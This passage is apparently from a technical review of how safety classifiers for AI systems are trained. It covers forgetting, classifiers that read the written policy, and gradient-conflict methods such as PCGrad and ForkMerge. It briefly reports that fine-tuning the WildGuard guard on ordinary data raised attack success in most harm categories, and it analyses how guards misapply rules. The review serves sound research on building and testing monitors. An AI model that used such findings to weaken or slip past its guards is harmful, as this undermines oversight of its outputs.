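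The same benchmark shows why average F1 is a poor way to compare guards. The 1B version of Llama Guard 3 averaged 0.485 and the 8B version 0.423, which Kang and colleagues present as evidence that smaller guards can do better. But the 1B version's F1 and recall imply a precision between 48% and 50% in every domain, about what random flagging would achieve, since half the test items are harmful. The 1B version seems to have flagged items at random, and its F1 was higher than the 8B version's because it flagged more of them.

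*When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) reports a more controlled experiment, in which only one guard's training changed. Researchers fine-tuned WildGuard, a guard for prompts and responses, on Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions and answers. Attacks then succeeded more often in 14 of 22 harm categories. The success rate rose by 30 percentage points for malware and hacking and by nearly 19 for hate and harassment. Rates such as 10.0% and 6.2% suggest that each category had only a handful of test prompts, so the individual figures are unreliable. The increase across so many categories is more convincing. Conflicting harm labels can't explain it, because Alpaca isn't a safety dataset. Updating the shared weights for another purpose was apparently enough to weaken the guard.

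Mo and colleagues saw forgetting in their shared guards after updating them with safety data, first on agent safety, then on physical harm, social risks, cybersecurity and non-violent misconduct. For RouteGuard, they trained a new specialist for each update, left the old ones unchanged and retrained the router. RouteGuard kept its scores much better than the shared guards did.

But the comparison was uneven because the router trained on a 20% sample from all the domains, including the old ones, while the shared guards trained only on the new domain. Mo and colleagues acknowledge that RouteGuard's update depends on this sample, but they don't report how a shared guard would perform with the same sample mixed into its training data. Mixing in old data this way, known as replay, is an established way to limit forgetting. *Knowledge-guided Continual Learning for Behavioral Analytics Systems*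 (2025) builds on it for classifiers of abusive posts.

UniGuard's results suggest that a shared guard can keep its old abilities if the update includes examples of its old task. Pham and colleagues started from an existing guard for prompts and responses and trained it to handle conversations and agent logs as well. On eight tests of the old abilities, F1 fell by 0.35 points on average and by about one point at most. Their training data included ordinary prompts and responses along with the new formats. The update also changed the input format more than the definition of harm, which may have made forgetting less likely.

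A team can rule out forgetting by freezing the shared model. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), from Ant Group, describes a guard for attacks on AI agents that adds a small output head for each new risk. Training a new head leaves the shared model and the other heads unchanged, so the scores for old risks can't change. Going from five heads to 50,000 added only 9 milliseconds per check. The developers also trained heads for attacks on agents on top of a frozen Llama Guard 3, which then outperformed every other outside guard on their three benchmarks.

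In the running example, the company could freeze its harassment classifier and train a threats head on the 1,000 target messages. The head would benefit from what the model had already learned about hostile language, and harassment scores would not change. But the head can use only the distinctions in the frozen representation. If training on harassment has taught the model to represent "you pathetic clown" and "I'll be waiting outside your house" in nearly the same way, the head will have trouble separating them.

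Freezing the old parts also doesn't stop a new one from raising the whole monitor's false-positive rate. Suppose a monitor has five heads or specialists, each of which wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, and any flag sends a message to review. The combined false-positive rate is 1% if all five wrongly flag the same messages and 5% if their mistakes never overlap. A sixth with the same error rate could add up to another percentage point without changing any of the older scores.

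## Experiments with classifiers that read the policy

Datasets with opposite labels no longer contradict each other if the classifier reads the policy. The company in the running example could then train on all 51,000 items without relabelling any. If it changed its threats policy, it would edit the policy text and keep the same classifier. This is the strongest argument for pooling all the data, and the two-cutoff example shows that pooling works in principle.

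In practice, training may do little to make a classifier use the policy text. Suppose that 200 of the 900 permitted messages in the company's own training data are insults. A classifier that ignores the policy and flags every insult, as the harassment labels require, would get those 200 wrong but could still fit everything else, giving it an error rate of 0.4% on the training data.

### Turning every dataset into yes/no questions

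*Shieldstral*'s developers at Mistral wrote a separate conversion for each source dataset. Every converted sample consists of an instruction, a yes/no question and the content to judge. The question names the harm, and the instruction sets the level of strictness, which is strict for disguised attacks, moderate for hate speech and toxicity, and lenient for datasets about response quality. Two datasets that use different severity thresholds can therefore keep their labels.

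Each dataset has its own instructions, so they also reveal which dataset an item came from. The classifier could learn a separate boundary for each dataset without learning what "lenient" means. The developers had a language model paraphrase the instructions, which prevents the classifier from relying on exact wording but not from recognising the dataset. They report no test that changes only the strictness.

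The developers paired the same content with questions that have different answers, so that the classifier would have to use the question. A "no" based only on a category missing from an item's labels will sometimes be wrong, so they had a language model check the labels and deleted items where its answer differed. They also had a language model rewrite harmless texts so that each broke one rule but not a neighbouring one, which added 4.4 million samples.

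The finished classifier, Shieldstral, has 3 billion parameters and an average F1 of 84.9% on text benchmarks, the same as the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard. On a test with 52 newly defined categories and their parent groups, it scored 91.3% and gpt-oss-safeguard 94.1%. This test is harder than most because its negatives are also harmful. For the question about physical violence, for example, the negatives describe kidnapping. Shieldstral scored 91.9% on the "violent threats" category, but the neighbouring category in this test is genocide, so the score doesn't show whether the classifier can tell threats from insults, which the company needs to know.

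The developers used a similar validation set to compare versions of the classifier. The last column is recalculated from their other figures.

| Training | Precision | Recall | F1 | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | 90.8 | 46.0 | 61.1 | 8–10% |
| Public and generated data | 75.9 | 95.0 | 84.4 | about 50% |
| Final merged model | 92.0 | 85.7 | 88.7 | 12–13% |

About 62% of the validation items were violations, so flagging everything would have given an F1 of about 77. The classifier trained only on public data scored below that because it missed more than half of the violations, although it rarely flagged the wrong harm. Adding the generated data raised F1 by 23 points, but much of the gain came from flagging more, since the classifier then flagged about half of the items that broke only a neighbouring rule. The developers fixed this over-flagging by merging the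 weights of three models: the one trained on all the data, the one trained on public data alone, and a general-purpose model. The merged model separates neighbouring harms much better than either of the first two.

The generated data also caused a small negative transfer. On Aegis 2.0 validation data, F1 fell from 88.5 to 87.1, and merging raised it to 88.0. The fall may be real, since it is about twice the difference between two methods of training on the same data (87.1 and 87.8).

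These results show that a small classifier can learn from very different datasets at once. It is unclear how much the policy text contributed, because the developers never trained on the same pool without the questions. Deleting disputed items before training also removed some label conflicts.

### Training on a single policy

A stricter test is to change the policy while keeping the content the same. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) does this with SafeEditBench, a benchmark of 62 image pairs. Each pair contains a harmful image and a copy edited to remove the harmful part, for instance by turning a weapon into a camera. People labelled every image under five policies. These range from L1, under which all the images are safe, to L5, which prohibits even a kiss and makes 59% of the images unsafe.

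Piao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model for images and text, on one policy at a time and tested it on all five. They used two training methods: supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce given answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model when its own answer gives the right verdict. Scores are accuracy for L1 and F1 for the other policies.

| Training | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
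|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5 | 20.6 | 37.4 | 70.9 | 70.3 |
| Supervised, on L1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reinforcement, on L1 | 50.0 | 20.6 | 35.0 | 71.0 | 65.7 |
| Supervised, on L4 | 62.7 | 14.6 | 41.0 | 73.7 | 58.4 |
| Reinforcement, on L4 | 43.2 | 19.2 | 38.6 | 75.2 | 73.6 |
| Supervised, on L5 | 40.7 | 19.2 | 41.0 | 73.0 | 84.4 |
| Reinforcement, on L5 | 42.4 | 18.4 | 37.8 | 71.6 | 72.9 |

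The correct answer in the L1 training data was always "safe", so supervised training on it taught the model to answer "safe" regardless of the image or the policy. Reinforcement learning avoided this collapse, but mainly because the model learned so little. After training on a policy under which everything is safe, it still flagged half of the images when tested on that policy.

Piao and colleagues' results don't support their description of training on L5 as similarly harmful. Supervised training on L5 lowered the model's score by about seven points on L1, which is around eight images, and by one point on L2, but raised it on the other three policies. The model also beat the one trained on L5 with reinforcement learning on every policy except L1. The case for reinforcement learning is stronger for training on L4, where supervised training lowered the model's L5 score by 12 points and reinforcement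 learning didn't lower it.

The difference was larger with the training data of LlavaGuard, an earlier image guard, which covers nine fixed categories. QwenGuard-7B, which had supervised training on this data, scored 84.6 on LlavaGuard's own benchmark but averaged only 32.8 across the five SafeEditBench policies. A model trained on the same data with reinforcement learning scored 71.8 on LlavaGuard's benchmark and averaged 45.6 across the five policies. QwenGuard had also lost some of its ability to follow instructions. When asked a multiple-choice question about how many cars were approaching in a picture, it replied with a safety assessment.

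Neither guard matched the untrained model's 48.7 on SafeEditBench. Reinforcement learning therefore reduced the damage from safety training but didn't teach the model to apply new policies. Neither method is likely to teach this from a single policy, because the policy text is the same in every example and so doesn't help the model choose an answer.

### Removing the rule that was broken

Some guards do train on many policies. DynaGuard, for example, judges conversations against a list of rules that the user writes. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, tested whether DynaGuard applies those rules. They took conversations that broke a rule and deleted only that rule from the list, which changes the correct verdict from unsafe to safe.

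Qwen3-4B, a general model, changed its verdict to safe in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it wrote out its reasoning first. DynaGuard-8B did so in only 36%, so it would usually keep enforcing a rule that an operator had deleted.

DynaGuard-8B does need some policy. When Li and colleagues removed the whole list of rules, all three models flagged almost nothing, and their F1 fell below 6%. DynaGuard-8B seems to have learned which kinds of content usually break rules, and it flags them whenever there is a list, whether or not the relevant rule is on it. An ordinary benchmark would miss this failure because the broken rule is always on the list.

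The exact percentages are uncertain for two reasons. Some conversations may break another rule that the annotators didn't record, so the guard would be right to keep flagging them. Li and colleagues also don't make clear whether violations that a model missed from the start count as changed verdicts. If they do, a model that flags very little would score well, which could inflate the result for the plain Qwen3-4B, whose F1 is only 26.9%. The comparison between DynaGuard-8B and the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B is more reliable because their F1 scores are close (56.6% and 55.1%).

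The order of the rules shouldn't affect the verdict, but on another benchmark, changing it lowered DynaGuard-8B's accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%, while the reasoning model stayed at about 77%. DynaGuard-8B had apparently learned where rules tend to appear in the list.

Li and colleagues built a guard, LPG-4B, to avoid these shortcuts. They paired each training example with a newly drawn list of rules in random order, sometimes mixing in rules from other datasets. LPG-4B does a short internal computation before it answers, in place of written reasoning. They tested it on an altered version of DynaBench, a benchmark for user-written rules. In this version, half of the lists are reordered, and 30% of the violations become safe because the rule they broke is missing. The alterations lowered DynaGuard-4B's accuracy from 71.8% to 59.5% and LPG-4B's from 73.9% to 72.2%.

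Most of LPG-4B's lead over DynaGuard-4B on the altered test probably comes from its training data, since a version without the internal computation still reached 68.1%. However, a good score on this test doesn't guarantee that a guard applies each rule. DynaGuard-8B reached 71.8% even though it did badly when its rules were removed. LPG-4B can't rely on the order of the rules, but it could still learn to flag anything that looks harmful, because the list for an unsafe training item always includes the broken rule, as Li and colleagues describe the data. They don't report how often LPG-4B's verdicts change when they remove only the broken rule.

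### The same image under opposite policies

*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures how well guards read the policy by testing them on the same image under two policies, one that blocks it and one that allows it. For instance, a medical policy permits nudity in an educational picture, while a family policy forbids it. A pair counts as correct only if the guard gets both verdicts right, so a guard that always gives the same answer for an image scores 0, and one that guesses each verdict at random scores 25 on average.

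| Model | Average F1 | Paired score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20.6 | 4.8 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 59.2 | 3.2 |
| SafeGuard-VL-RL-7B | 51.0 | 4.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 76.9 | 72.1 |

GuardReasoner-VL-3B has a respectable F1, but its paired score is far below chance, so it must nearly always give the same verdict under both policies. The same is true of SafeGuard-VL-RL-7B, which Piao and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning. Its better results on SafeEditBench evidently don't mean that it adjusts its verdicts to the policy.

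Song and colleagues trained PolicyShiftGuard in two stages. In the first, they randomised the order and names of the policies. In the second, they used matched examples, each showing the same image under a blocking and an allowing policy, and added a loss that compares the two:

pair loss = max(0, m − (unsafe score under the blocking policy − unsafe score under the allowing policy))

The loss is zero only when the first score exceeds the second by at least the margin m. If m is 1 and the scores are 3.0 and 2.9, the loss is 0.9. A guard that ignores the policy gives both prompts the same score, so its loss is m on every pair.

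This loss turned out to be essential, as the average F1 scores for the two model sizes show:

| Training | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 65.8 | 72.9 |
| With matched examples, no pair loss | 56.1 | 59.2 |
| With matched examples and pair loss | 66.7 | 76.9 |

Without the pair loss, adding the matched examples lowered F1 by about 10 points for the smaller model and 14 for the larger. This is a clear case of negative transfer in a guard that reads the policy. The labels didn't contradict each other, because every example came with the policy that determined its label. But if a model barely uses the policy, training it on the same image labelled both safe and unsafe has the same effect as a label conflict. This explanation seems likely to me, though Song and colleagues didn't test it directly.

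Even with the pair loss, the second stage made the 7B model worse on policies like those in the first stage. Its paired score on those policies fell from 83.1 to 73.8, while its paired score on new policies rose from 57.5 to 70.4. A team that doesn't expect to change its policy might do better without the second stage.

Having models write out their reasoning before answering gave mixed results. It raised the paired score of Qwen3.5-4B, a general model with no guard training, from 4.4 to 17.8, in line with what Li and colleagues found for Qwen3-4B. It also increased the time per image from 0.09 to 20 seconds. Song and colleagues then trained versions of their own guard to reason, using reinforcement learning in the second stage, but these did worse than the versions that answered directly. The 7B guard's average F1 was 64.6 with reasoning and 76.9 without it. Reasoning seems to help a model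 that has no training in applying policies, but direct training on matched pairs works better.

PolicyShiftGuard-7B also scored 61.7 on SafeEditBench, where Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model it started from, scored 48.7. Its training was supervised, so the poor results of supervised training in Piao and colleagues' experiments have more to do with the lack of varied policies than with the method.

### Borrowing examples of rule-following

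Adding policies to the training data can improve a guard on similar policies without helping it much on new ones. Pham and colleagues trained UniGuard without any custom policies and then added examples built from the training half of PolicyGuardBench, a benchmark that checks AI agents' actions against written rules. F1 on the test half rose from 64.78 to 70.26. It rose only from 74.93 to 75.32 on DynaBench, which supplies different written rules, and from 66.40 to 66.54 on a benchmark of agent records without custom rules.

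A high F1 on a policy benchmark may mostly reflect familiarity with the input format. The guard that UniGuard was built from scored 4.26 on PolicyGuardBench. Training it on the same safety cases in several formats, with no custom policies, raised the score to 64.78, so most of the improvement can't have come from practice at applying written rules.

Borrowed data can help with new policies even when it has nothing to do with harm. *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) added topic-following data to the training set of a safety guard. The data consists of 1,080 conversations with a chatbot that has instructions about which subjects it may discuss, each labelled by whether the user strayed from them. A question about holidays might be fine for a travel assistant but off-topic for a bank's, so the guard has to use the instructions to predict the label and can't rely on general patterns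 of harm.

They tested the guard on four categories that were missing from its safety training:

| Category | Safety data only | With topic-following data |
|---|---|---|
| Financial advice | 0.722 | 0.748 |
| Legal advice | 0.875 | 0.890 |
| Medical advice | 0.895 | 0.941 |
| Requests for sexual or violent images | 0.699 | 0.772 |

F1 rose in all four new categories when topic-following data was added to training. Results on familiar kinds of harm were mixed, with F1 rising from 0.770 to 0.810 on OpenAI's moderation data but falling from 0.883 to 0.862 on XSTest. The prompts for the new categories were machine-written. Ghosh and colleagues also didn't compare topic-following data with an equal amount of extra safety data, so part of the gain could come from having more examples. Topic-following resembles the advice categories, since both involve deciding whether a chatbot should discuss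 a subject. That may explain some of the gain on advice, but it can't easily explain the gain on image requests, which was the largest.

The company in the running example can make its borrowed data more useful by choosing examples whose labels depend on the policy. It could take 5,000 insults from the harassment dataset, have annotators check them against the threats policy, and train on each one twice, once with each policy. If the threats policy permits nearly all of them, a classifier that ignored the policy text and flagged every insult would be wrong on about 9% of the enlarged training set, compared with 0.4% of the original. Inan and colleagues used a simpler version of this for Llama Guard when they deleted the violated categories from the policy text and changed the label to "safe". But this works reliably only if the old labels list every rule the item breaks. If an insult also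 contains an unlabeled threat, deleting the harassment rule and marking the message "safe" would teach the classifier to miss threats.

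## Measurements of gradient conflict

Measuring transfer gain requires training at least one extra classifier for every candidate source. Measuring gradients takes much less compute. A few batches of examples are enough to show whether two datasets push the model's weights in the same or opposite directions. Many researchers have blamed negative transfer on datasets that push in opposite directions, and some have built training methods to prevent it. Experiments that measured both the directions and the final scores mostly don't support this explanation. These experiments cover images, general language tasks, molecules and metals, but none used a safety classifier.

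A gradient lists, for each weight in a model, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Training changes each weight the opposite way, and the list of those changes is the update. Suppose that a harassment head and a threats head share a model with only two weights. A batch of harassment messages might give the update (3, 1), which raises the first weight by three small units and the second by one. A batch of threats data might give (−1, 2). Gradient cosine similarity measures how far two updates s and t point the same way:

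cos(s, t) = (s · t) / (|s| × |t|)

The dot product s · t is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two updates, and |s| and |t| are the updates' lengths. The cosine is 1 when the updates point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 when they point in opposite directions. A negative value counts as a gradient conflict.

Label conflicts can cause gradient conflicts. If two policies give an insult opposite labels, they push a classifier with a single output in exactly opposite directions, so the cosine between their gradients is −1. With separate heads, the update to the shared layers also depends on each head's weights, so opposite labels don't necessarily produce a negative cosine.

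### When a conflict raises the target loss

For the harassment update (3, 1) and the threats update (−1, 2), the cosine is (−3 + 2) / (√10 × √5), or about −0.14. This is a conflict by the usual definition, but pooling the two datasets still lowers both losses if the step is very small. Pooling adds the updates and moves the weights by (2, 3). Each dataset's loss falls in proportion to the dot product of this step with the dataset's own update, which is 2 × 3 + 3 × 1 = 9 for harassment and 2 × (−1) + 3 × 2 = 4 for threats.

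Now suppose the harassment update is (10, 0) and the threats update is (−1, 1). The sum is (9, 1), and its product with the threats update is −9 + 1 = −8. The loss on threats rises. The cosine is lower here (−0.71), but the harassment update is also seven times as long as the threats update. With a source weight of λ, a small step lowers the target loss only if

|t| + λ × |s| × cos(s, t) > 0

A cosine therefore means little without the lengths of the two updates and the weight λ. When the updates are equally long and λ is 1 or less, a small pooled step can't raise the target loss, whatever the cosine. With equally long updates and λ at 50, as when the company in the running example counts every item equally, any cosine below −0.02 raises the target loss. In the example with (10, 0), lowering λ to between 0.1 and 0.2 would reduce both losses.

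### Removing the conflicting part

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, proposed a different repair called PCGrad. When the cosine is negative, PCGrad removes from each update the part that points against the other:

new s = s − (s · t / |t|²) × t

The new t follows from the same formula with s and t swapped. For (10, 0) and (−1, 1), s · t is −10. The harassment update becomes (10, 0) + 5 × (−1, 1) = (5, 5), and the threats update becomes (−1, 1) + 0.1 × (10, 0) = (0, 1). Their sum is (5, 6). Its dot product with the original threats update is 1 instead of −8, so the loss on threats now falls, and the loss on harassment still falls.

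With two datasets, PCGrad is equivalent to changing their weights. The step (5, 6) equals 1.1 × (10, 0) + 6 × (−1, 1), which has the same direction as a step with λ = 0.18. PCGrad recalculates this weight at every step, whereas an ordinary λ stays fixed.

PCGrad treats the two datasets alike, although a company that borrows data cares about only one. It also provides no way to choose between conflicting labels. If the updates are (3, 0) and (−3, 0), both become zero and the model learns nothing from them. Yu and colleagues prove that, for two losses with a simple bowl shape, PCGrad reaches either the lowest combined loss or a point where the updates are exactly opposed, as in this example. They expect the randomness of small batches to keep training from getting stuck there. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021), which presents a rival method, CAGrad, points out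 that the guarantee covers only two tasks. It adds that PCGrad works well only if the tasks are handled in random order, which suggests that removing the conflicting part isn't always right.

Yu and colleagues expect a negative cosine to cause damage when one update is also much longer than the other and the loss surface curves sharply, so that a step helps the dominant task less than the gradient predicts and hurts the other task more. They don't claim that a negative cosine is harmful by itself. Their clearest results come from simulated robot arms, where one shared controller learned about 70% of 50 manipulation tasks with PCGrad and fewer than half without it. Separate controllers for each task eventually did as well but needed about 15 million more samples. The improvements in image classification were smaller. Adding PCGrad to a strong existing method raised accuracy on 20 tasks from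 74.7% to 77.5%.

### Cosine and transfer gain

To test whether conflict causes negative transfer, Jiang and colleagues measured both on the same training steps. They used DomainNet, which contains 345 categories of pictures in six styles, with paintings or quick line drawings as the target and a mix of four other styles as the source. They first trained an image network on the target alone for 25,000 steps. From that starting point, they repeatedly drew a batch from each dataset, calculated the cosine and took a single combined step, with λ set to one of six values from 0 to 1. They calculated each step's transfer gain on a validation set.

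Transfer gain was not strongly correlated with the cosine similarity between the gradients. Negative transfer was sometimes worse when the gradients were closely aligned. The source weight had a large effect here too.

Their explanation is that the cosine is computed from the training loss, while transfer gain depends on performance on new examples. A source that makes the model fit the target data more slowly may also reduce overfitting. To check this, they replaced the source task with weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero and contains no information about any other task. Its gradient can also conflict with the target's, and the plot looked similar.

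The experiment has two weaknesses. The effect of a single step may differ from that of a whole training run, and Jiang and colleagues criticise other methods for relying on one-step estimates. The cosines are also noisy. A batch of 48 pictures covers at most 48 of the 345 categories, so much of each gradient depends on which pictures are in the batch. This noise pushes the measured cosine towards zero. If it makes up nine tenths of each gradient's squared length, a true cosine of −0.4 would be measured as about −0.04. Most of the measured cosines were close to zero, so the weak correlation may be partly due to noise.

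Their full training runs don't have these weaknesses, and editing gradients did little to prevent negative transfer in those runs. The table gives accuracy in percent, with all the other styles as sources.

| Training | Paintings | Line drawings | Average of six styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target only | 71.8 | 73.0 | 69.8 |
| All styles, equal weights | 67.2 | 50.8 | 63.0 |
| PCGrad | 68.2 | 50.4 | 63.3 |
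| CAGrad | 69.4 | 53.6 | 64.7 |
| Source use adjusted by cosine | 67.6 | 56.6 | 62.3 |
| All styles, then target only | 72.7 | 73.0 | 70.4 |
| ForkMerge | 73.5 | 73.0 | 71.1 |

Equal weighting lowered the score on line drawings by 22 points, and PCGrad did not reduce the drop. Training on all the styles and then fine-tuning on the target avoided the drop.

Jiang and colleagues propose ForkMerge, a method that doesn't use the cosine. It copies the model at regular intervals and trains one copy on the target and the other on target and source together. It then averages the two sets of weights in whatever proportion scores best on target validation data, and repeats the process. If the source does only harm, the best proportion for the second copy is zero. When source and target were weighted equally, 23 of 30 pairs of styles showed negative transfer, and ForkMerge avoided it in all 30. However,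 the method needs a validation set large enough to detect small differences, and the company in the running example has only 200 labelled threats for training, validation and testing combined.

### Language models that share everything

In a text-to-text model, all tasks share the same weights, and a prefix in the input names the task. This resembles a classifier that reads the policy. Mueller, Andrews and Dredze (2022), in *Do Text-to-Text Multi-Task Learners Suffer from Task Conflict?*, compared this design with one that has a separate head for each task. They built both from T5, a pretrained language model, and trained them on two collections of language tasks, GLUE and DecaNLP. In the part of the model that both designs share, directional conflict changed in much the same way during training.

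They also report similar transfer, with both designs losing about two points on GLUE. Their scores for individual tasks don't match those averages. Averaging the task scores gives a loss of 0.9 points from joint training for the separate heads and a gain of 1.0 for the text-to-text model. This makes the cosine look even less useful, because the two designs had similar levels of conflict but average effects in opposite directions.

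One of two further tests that changed only the text removed the task prefixes, so the model had to infer the task from the input. Directional conflict was slightly lower late in training, but the average GLUE score was much worse, at about 70 versus 75.6 with the prefixes. A team comparing only the cosines would have chosen the worse model.

They also changed the label words. Accuracy was lower when tasks shared answer letters than when every label had its own letter, but the measured conflict didn't change. Many guards answer "yes" or "no" for every harm category, so they might benefit from distinct labels. This is a guess, because the experiment used general language tasks and arbitrary letters.

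The same three researchers studied conflict over entire training runs in *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?* (2024). They trained each of a few target tasks from CIFAR-100, an image collection divided into 20 tasks of five categories each, with different random sets of the other tasks. More conflict was associated with several signs of poorer optimisation, but had almost no correlation with accuracy on new images. For recognising fish, the set of companion tasks with the most conflict gave the best accuracy.

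Part of this result may come from how they measured conflict. They took the cosine between the target's gradient and the sum of all the gradients, including the target's own. If all the gradients are equally long and at right angles to each other, this cosine is 0.71 with two tasks and 0.22 with 20. It therefore falls as tasks are added, even if no two tasks conflict. Adding tasks also adds training data, which could explain the high accuracy on fish.

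Another of their experiments shows why the training loss is a poor guide. They divided a collection of clothing pictures into two halves and used one half as the target. Joint training with the other half improved accuracy on the target, but joint training with the same half after its labels were shuffled reduced it. Both effects appeared within a few epochs (passes through the data) and were visible between models with the same training loss. The model trained with shuffled labels was therefore less accurate on new pictures even when it fit the target data equally well.

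### Gradients from different inputs

Gradient cosines did predict the effect of joint training in one set of experiments. Zhang and Cheng (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning*, studied models that predict molecular properties. One of their datasets records 27 kinds of side effect for 1,427 drugs, with a label for every drug in every category. They calculated the gradient cosine for each of the 351 pairs of categories and found that it correlated with the correlation between the pair's labels at r = 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship.

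That figure concerns labels. Zhang and Cheng tested transfer on another dataset, which has 12 toxicity tests. For each of the 66 pairs, they compared a joint model with two separate ones. The cosine correlated with the benefit of joint training at r = 0.71. Pairs with a cosine above 0.05 gained 2.3% on average, and pairs below 0.02 lost 1.8%. The benefit is an average over both tasks, so a pair could show a benefit even if one task got worse.

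They then reduced the overlap, meaning the number of molecules labelled for both tasks divided by the number labelled for either. The agreement between cosines and label correlations weakened:

| Overlap | Correlation (r) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.79 |
| 80% | 0.72 |
| 60% | 0.66 |
| 50% | 0.70 |
| 40% | 0.53 |
| 30% | 0.25 |
| 20% | 0.22 |
| 10% | 0.15 |

The paper says that this experiment used the side-effect data, but the results cover 66 pairs instead of 351 and start at 0.79 instead of 0.94. The decline also overstates how badly the gradients fail, because the label correlations themselves become unreliable when there are few shared molecules. Zhang and Cheng attribute about half of the decline to this.

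Overlap between the inputs matters because a gradient depends on the inputs as well as the labels. In a classifier that gives each word one weight, a word that doesn't occur in a batch contributes nothing to the gradient, so the gradients of two batches with no words in common have a cosine of 0, regardless of the two policies. In a neural network the separation is less complete, but short forum posts and long chatbot conversations may still produce different gradients under the same policy.

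This could explain why the other experiments found so little. The styles in DomainNet and the tasks in CIFAR-100 have no pictures in common, and the GLUE tasks mostly use different texts. Datasets for different harm categories usually don't share texts either. The harassment and threats datasets in the running example have zero overlap. But applying the result to moderation is an inference, because Zhang and Cheng tested only molecules. They say the threshold of roughly 30% to 40% may be quite different for text.

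Their claim that gradients carry no information at zero overlap is too strong. If a team randomly splits its harassment dataset in two, the halves share no messages, but their gradients should point in similar directions because both halves have the same kind of content and the same labeling rule. Without shared messages, however, a low cosine is hard to interpret because it could come from different rules or merely from different content.

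If the company had annotators label 500 harassment messages under the threats policy, it could calculate both gradients on those messages. Each message would then have two labels, so the company could also count the conflicts directly. The correlation of 0.94 between cosines and label correlations suggests that the gradients would add little to that count. Datasets that label every item in every category, such as PKU-SafeRLHF, don't have the overlap problem, and they allow the same direct comparison.

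### Damage with almost no measured conflict

Kang (2025), in *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction*, found clear negative transfer even though the average cosine between the gradients for electrical resistance and hardness was practically zero (−0.0002). Kang trained a small network on 52,388 measurements of resistance, 800 of hardness and 840 labels for whether an alloy forms a glass. Few alloys had more than one kind of label. Joint training lowered R², the share of the variation that the model explains, from 0.897 to 0.842 for resistance and from 0.832 to 0.724 for hardness.

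Kang also reports in the abstract that the gradients were misaligned by 66–75°. Those angles come from two textbook formulas, not from the network. An angle below 90° would mean a positive cosine.

The measured value is also hard to interpret. Hardness measurements make up only 1.5% of the training data, and each batch had 32 items. If Kang drew the batches at random, about 62% of them contained no hardness measurement, and most of the others contained just one. Cosines from such batches would be close to zero even if the two tasks conflicted considerably.

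The amount of source data had a much clearer effect. Kang repeated the joint training with smaller samples of the resistance data:

| Resistance measurements | R² for hardness |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.830 |
| 5,000 | 0.866 |
| 10,000 | 0.845 |
| 25,000 | 0.756 |
| 52,388 | 0.668 |

The score rises and then falls, as in De Silva and colleagues' image experiments. Whether 5,000 measurements helped depends on the baseline, because a network trained only on hardness scored 0.832 in the main comparison but 0.868 in another experiment. The later fall is so large that the choice of baseline doesn't matter. The full dataset has 65 resistance measurements for every hardness measurement, close to the 50 to 1 ratio in the running example.

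In the other experiment, Kang first trained the shared layers on resistance, then froze them and trained only a hardness head. This scored 0.860, about the same as training on hardness alone. The features learned from resistance were therefore good enough for predicting hardness, and the damage came from training on both at once.

For the glass-forming label, joint training with an added module for exchanging information between tasks raised recall from 61.7% to 72.2%. But the area under the ROC curve, which measures ranking at all thresholds, fell slightly, from 0.923 to 0.912. The extra recall probably came from a different operating point, and adjusting the separate classifier's threshold might have achieved the same.

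Kang concludes that gradient conflict harmed the hardness predictions, because PCGrad raised their score from 0.761 to 0.855. This doesn't follow, since PCGrad also changes how much weight each task gets. Suppose the cosine in some batch is −0.03 and the resistance update is 50 times as long as the hardness update. PCGrad then multiplies the hardness update by 1 + 0.03 × 50 = 2.5 and leaves the resistance update almost unchanged. The improvement could come from this extra weight. The resistance score also fell from 0.874 to 0.852, as expected if hardness gained weight at its expense.

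### Plain weighting as a rival

If PCGrad works by changing the weights, a team might do as well by choosing good weights directly. Two papers tested gradient-editing methods against simpler training. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) found that adding up the losses matched or beat the specialised methods, provided that training also used standard techniques against overfitting and instability. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) found in large experiments on language and vision tasks that the specialised methods gave no improvement over what ordinary training on a weighted average of the losses could achieve.

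Kurin and colleagues suggest that the specialised methods work partly by limiting overfitting, which ordinary techniques can do with less computation. Most of the specialised methods need a separate gradient for each task, which takes more memory and time. A 2024 study by Mueller, Dredze and Andrews supports the main finding but only part of this explanation. They tested PCGrad and two other methods and found no significant change in accuracy on most tasks. As Kurin and colleagues had observed, the methods sometimes made the model fit a task's training data less closely, but the model didn't consistently do better on new examples of those tasks.

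Later results in favour of gradient editing often lack a comparison with well-chosen weights. Kang's main experiments gave hardness a weight of 65, and the scores for hardness were 0.694 and 0.724. The baseline for the PCGrad tests used a weight of 10 and scored 0.761, an improvement Kang attributes to the milder weights. The choice of weight alone therefore seems to have mattered a good deal, and a search over more values might have closed much of the remaining gap to PCGrad's 0.855.

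In one experiment, Jiang and colleagues tried a range of fixed task weights and chose among them by validation score. They trained a house-number classifier on 1,000 labelled images, with auxiliary tasks that needed no labels, such as predicting how far an image had been rotated. The error rate was 7.83% with equal weights, 7.02% when the auxiliary tasks were adjusted by gradient cosine, and 6.07% with the chosen fixed weights. ForkMerge, which also chooses its weights by validation score, had the lowest error rate, 5.49%.

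## Measures of task similarity

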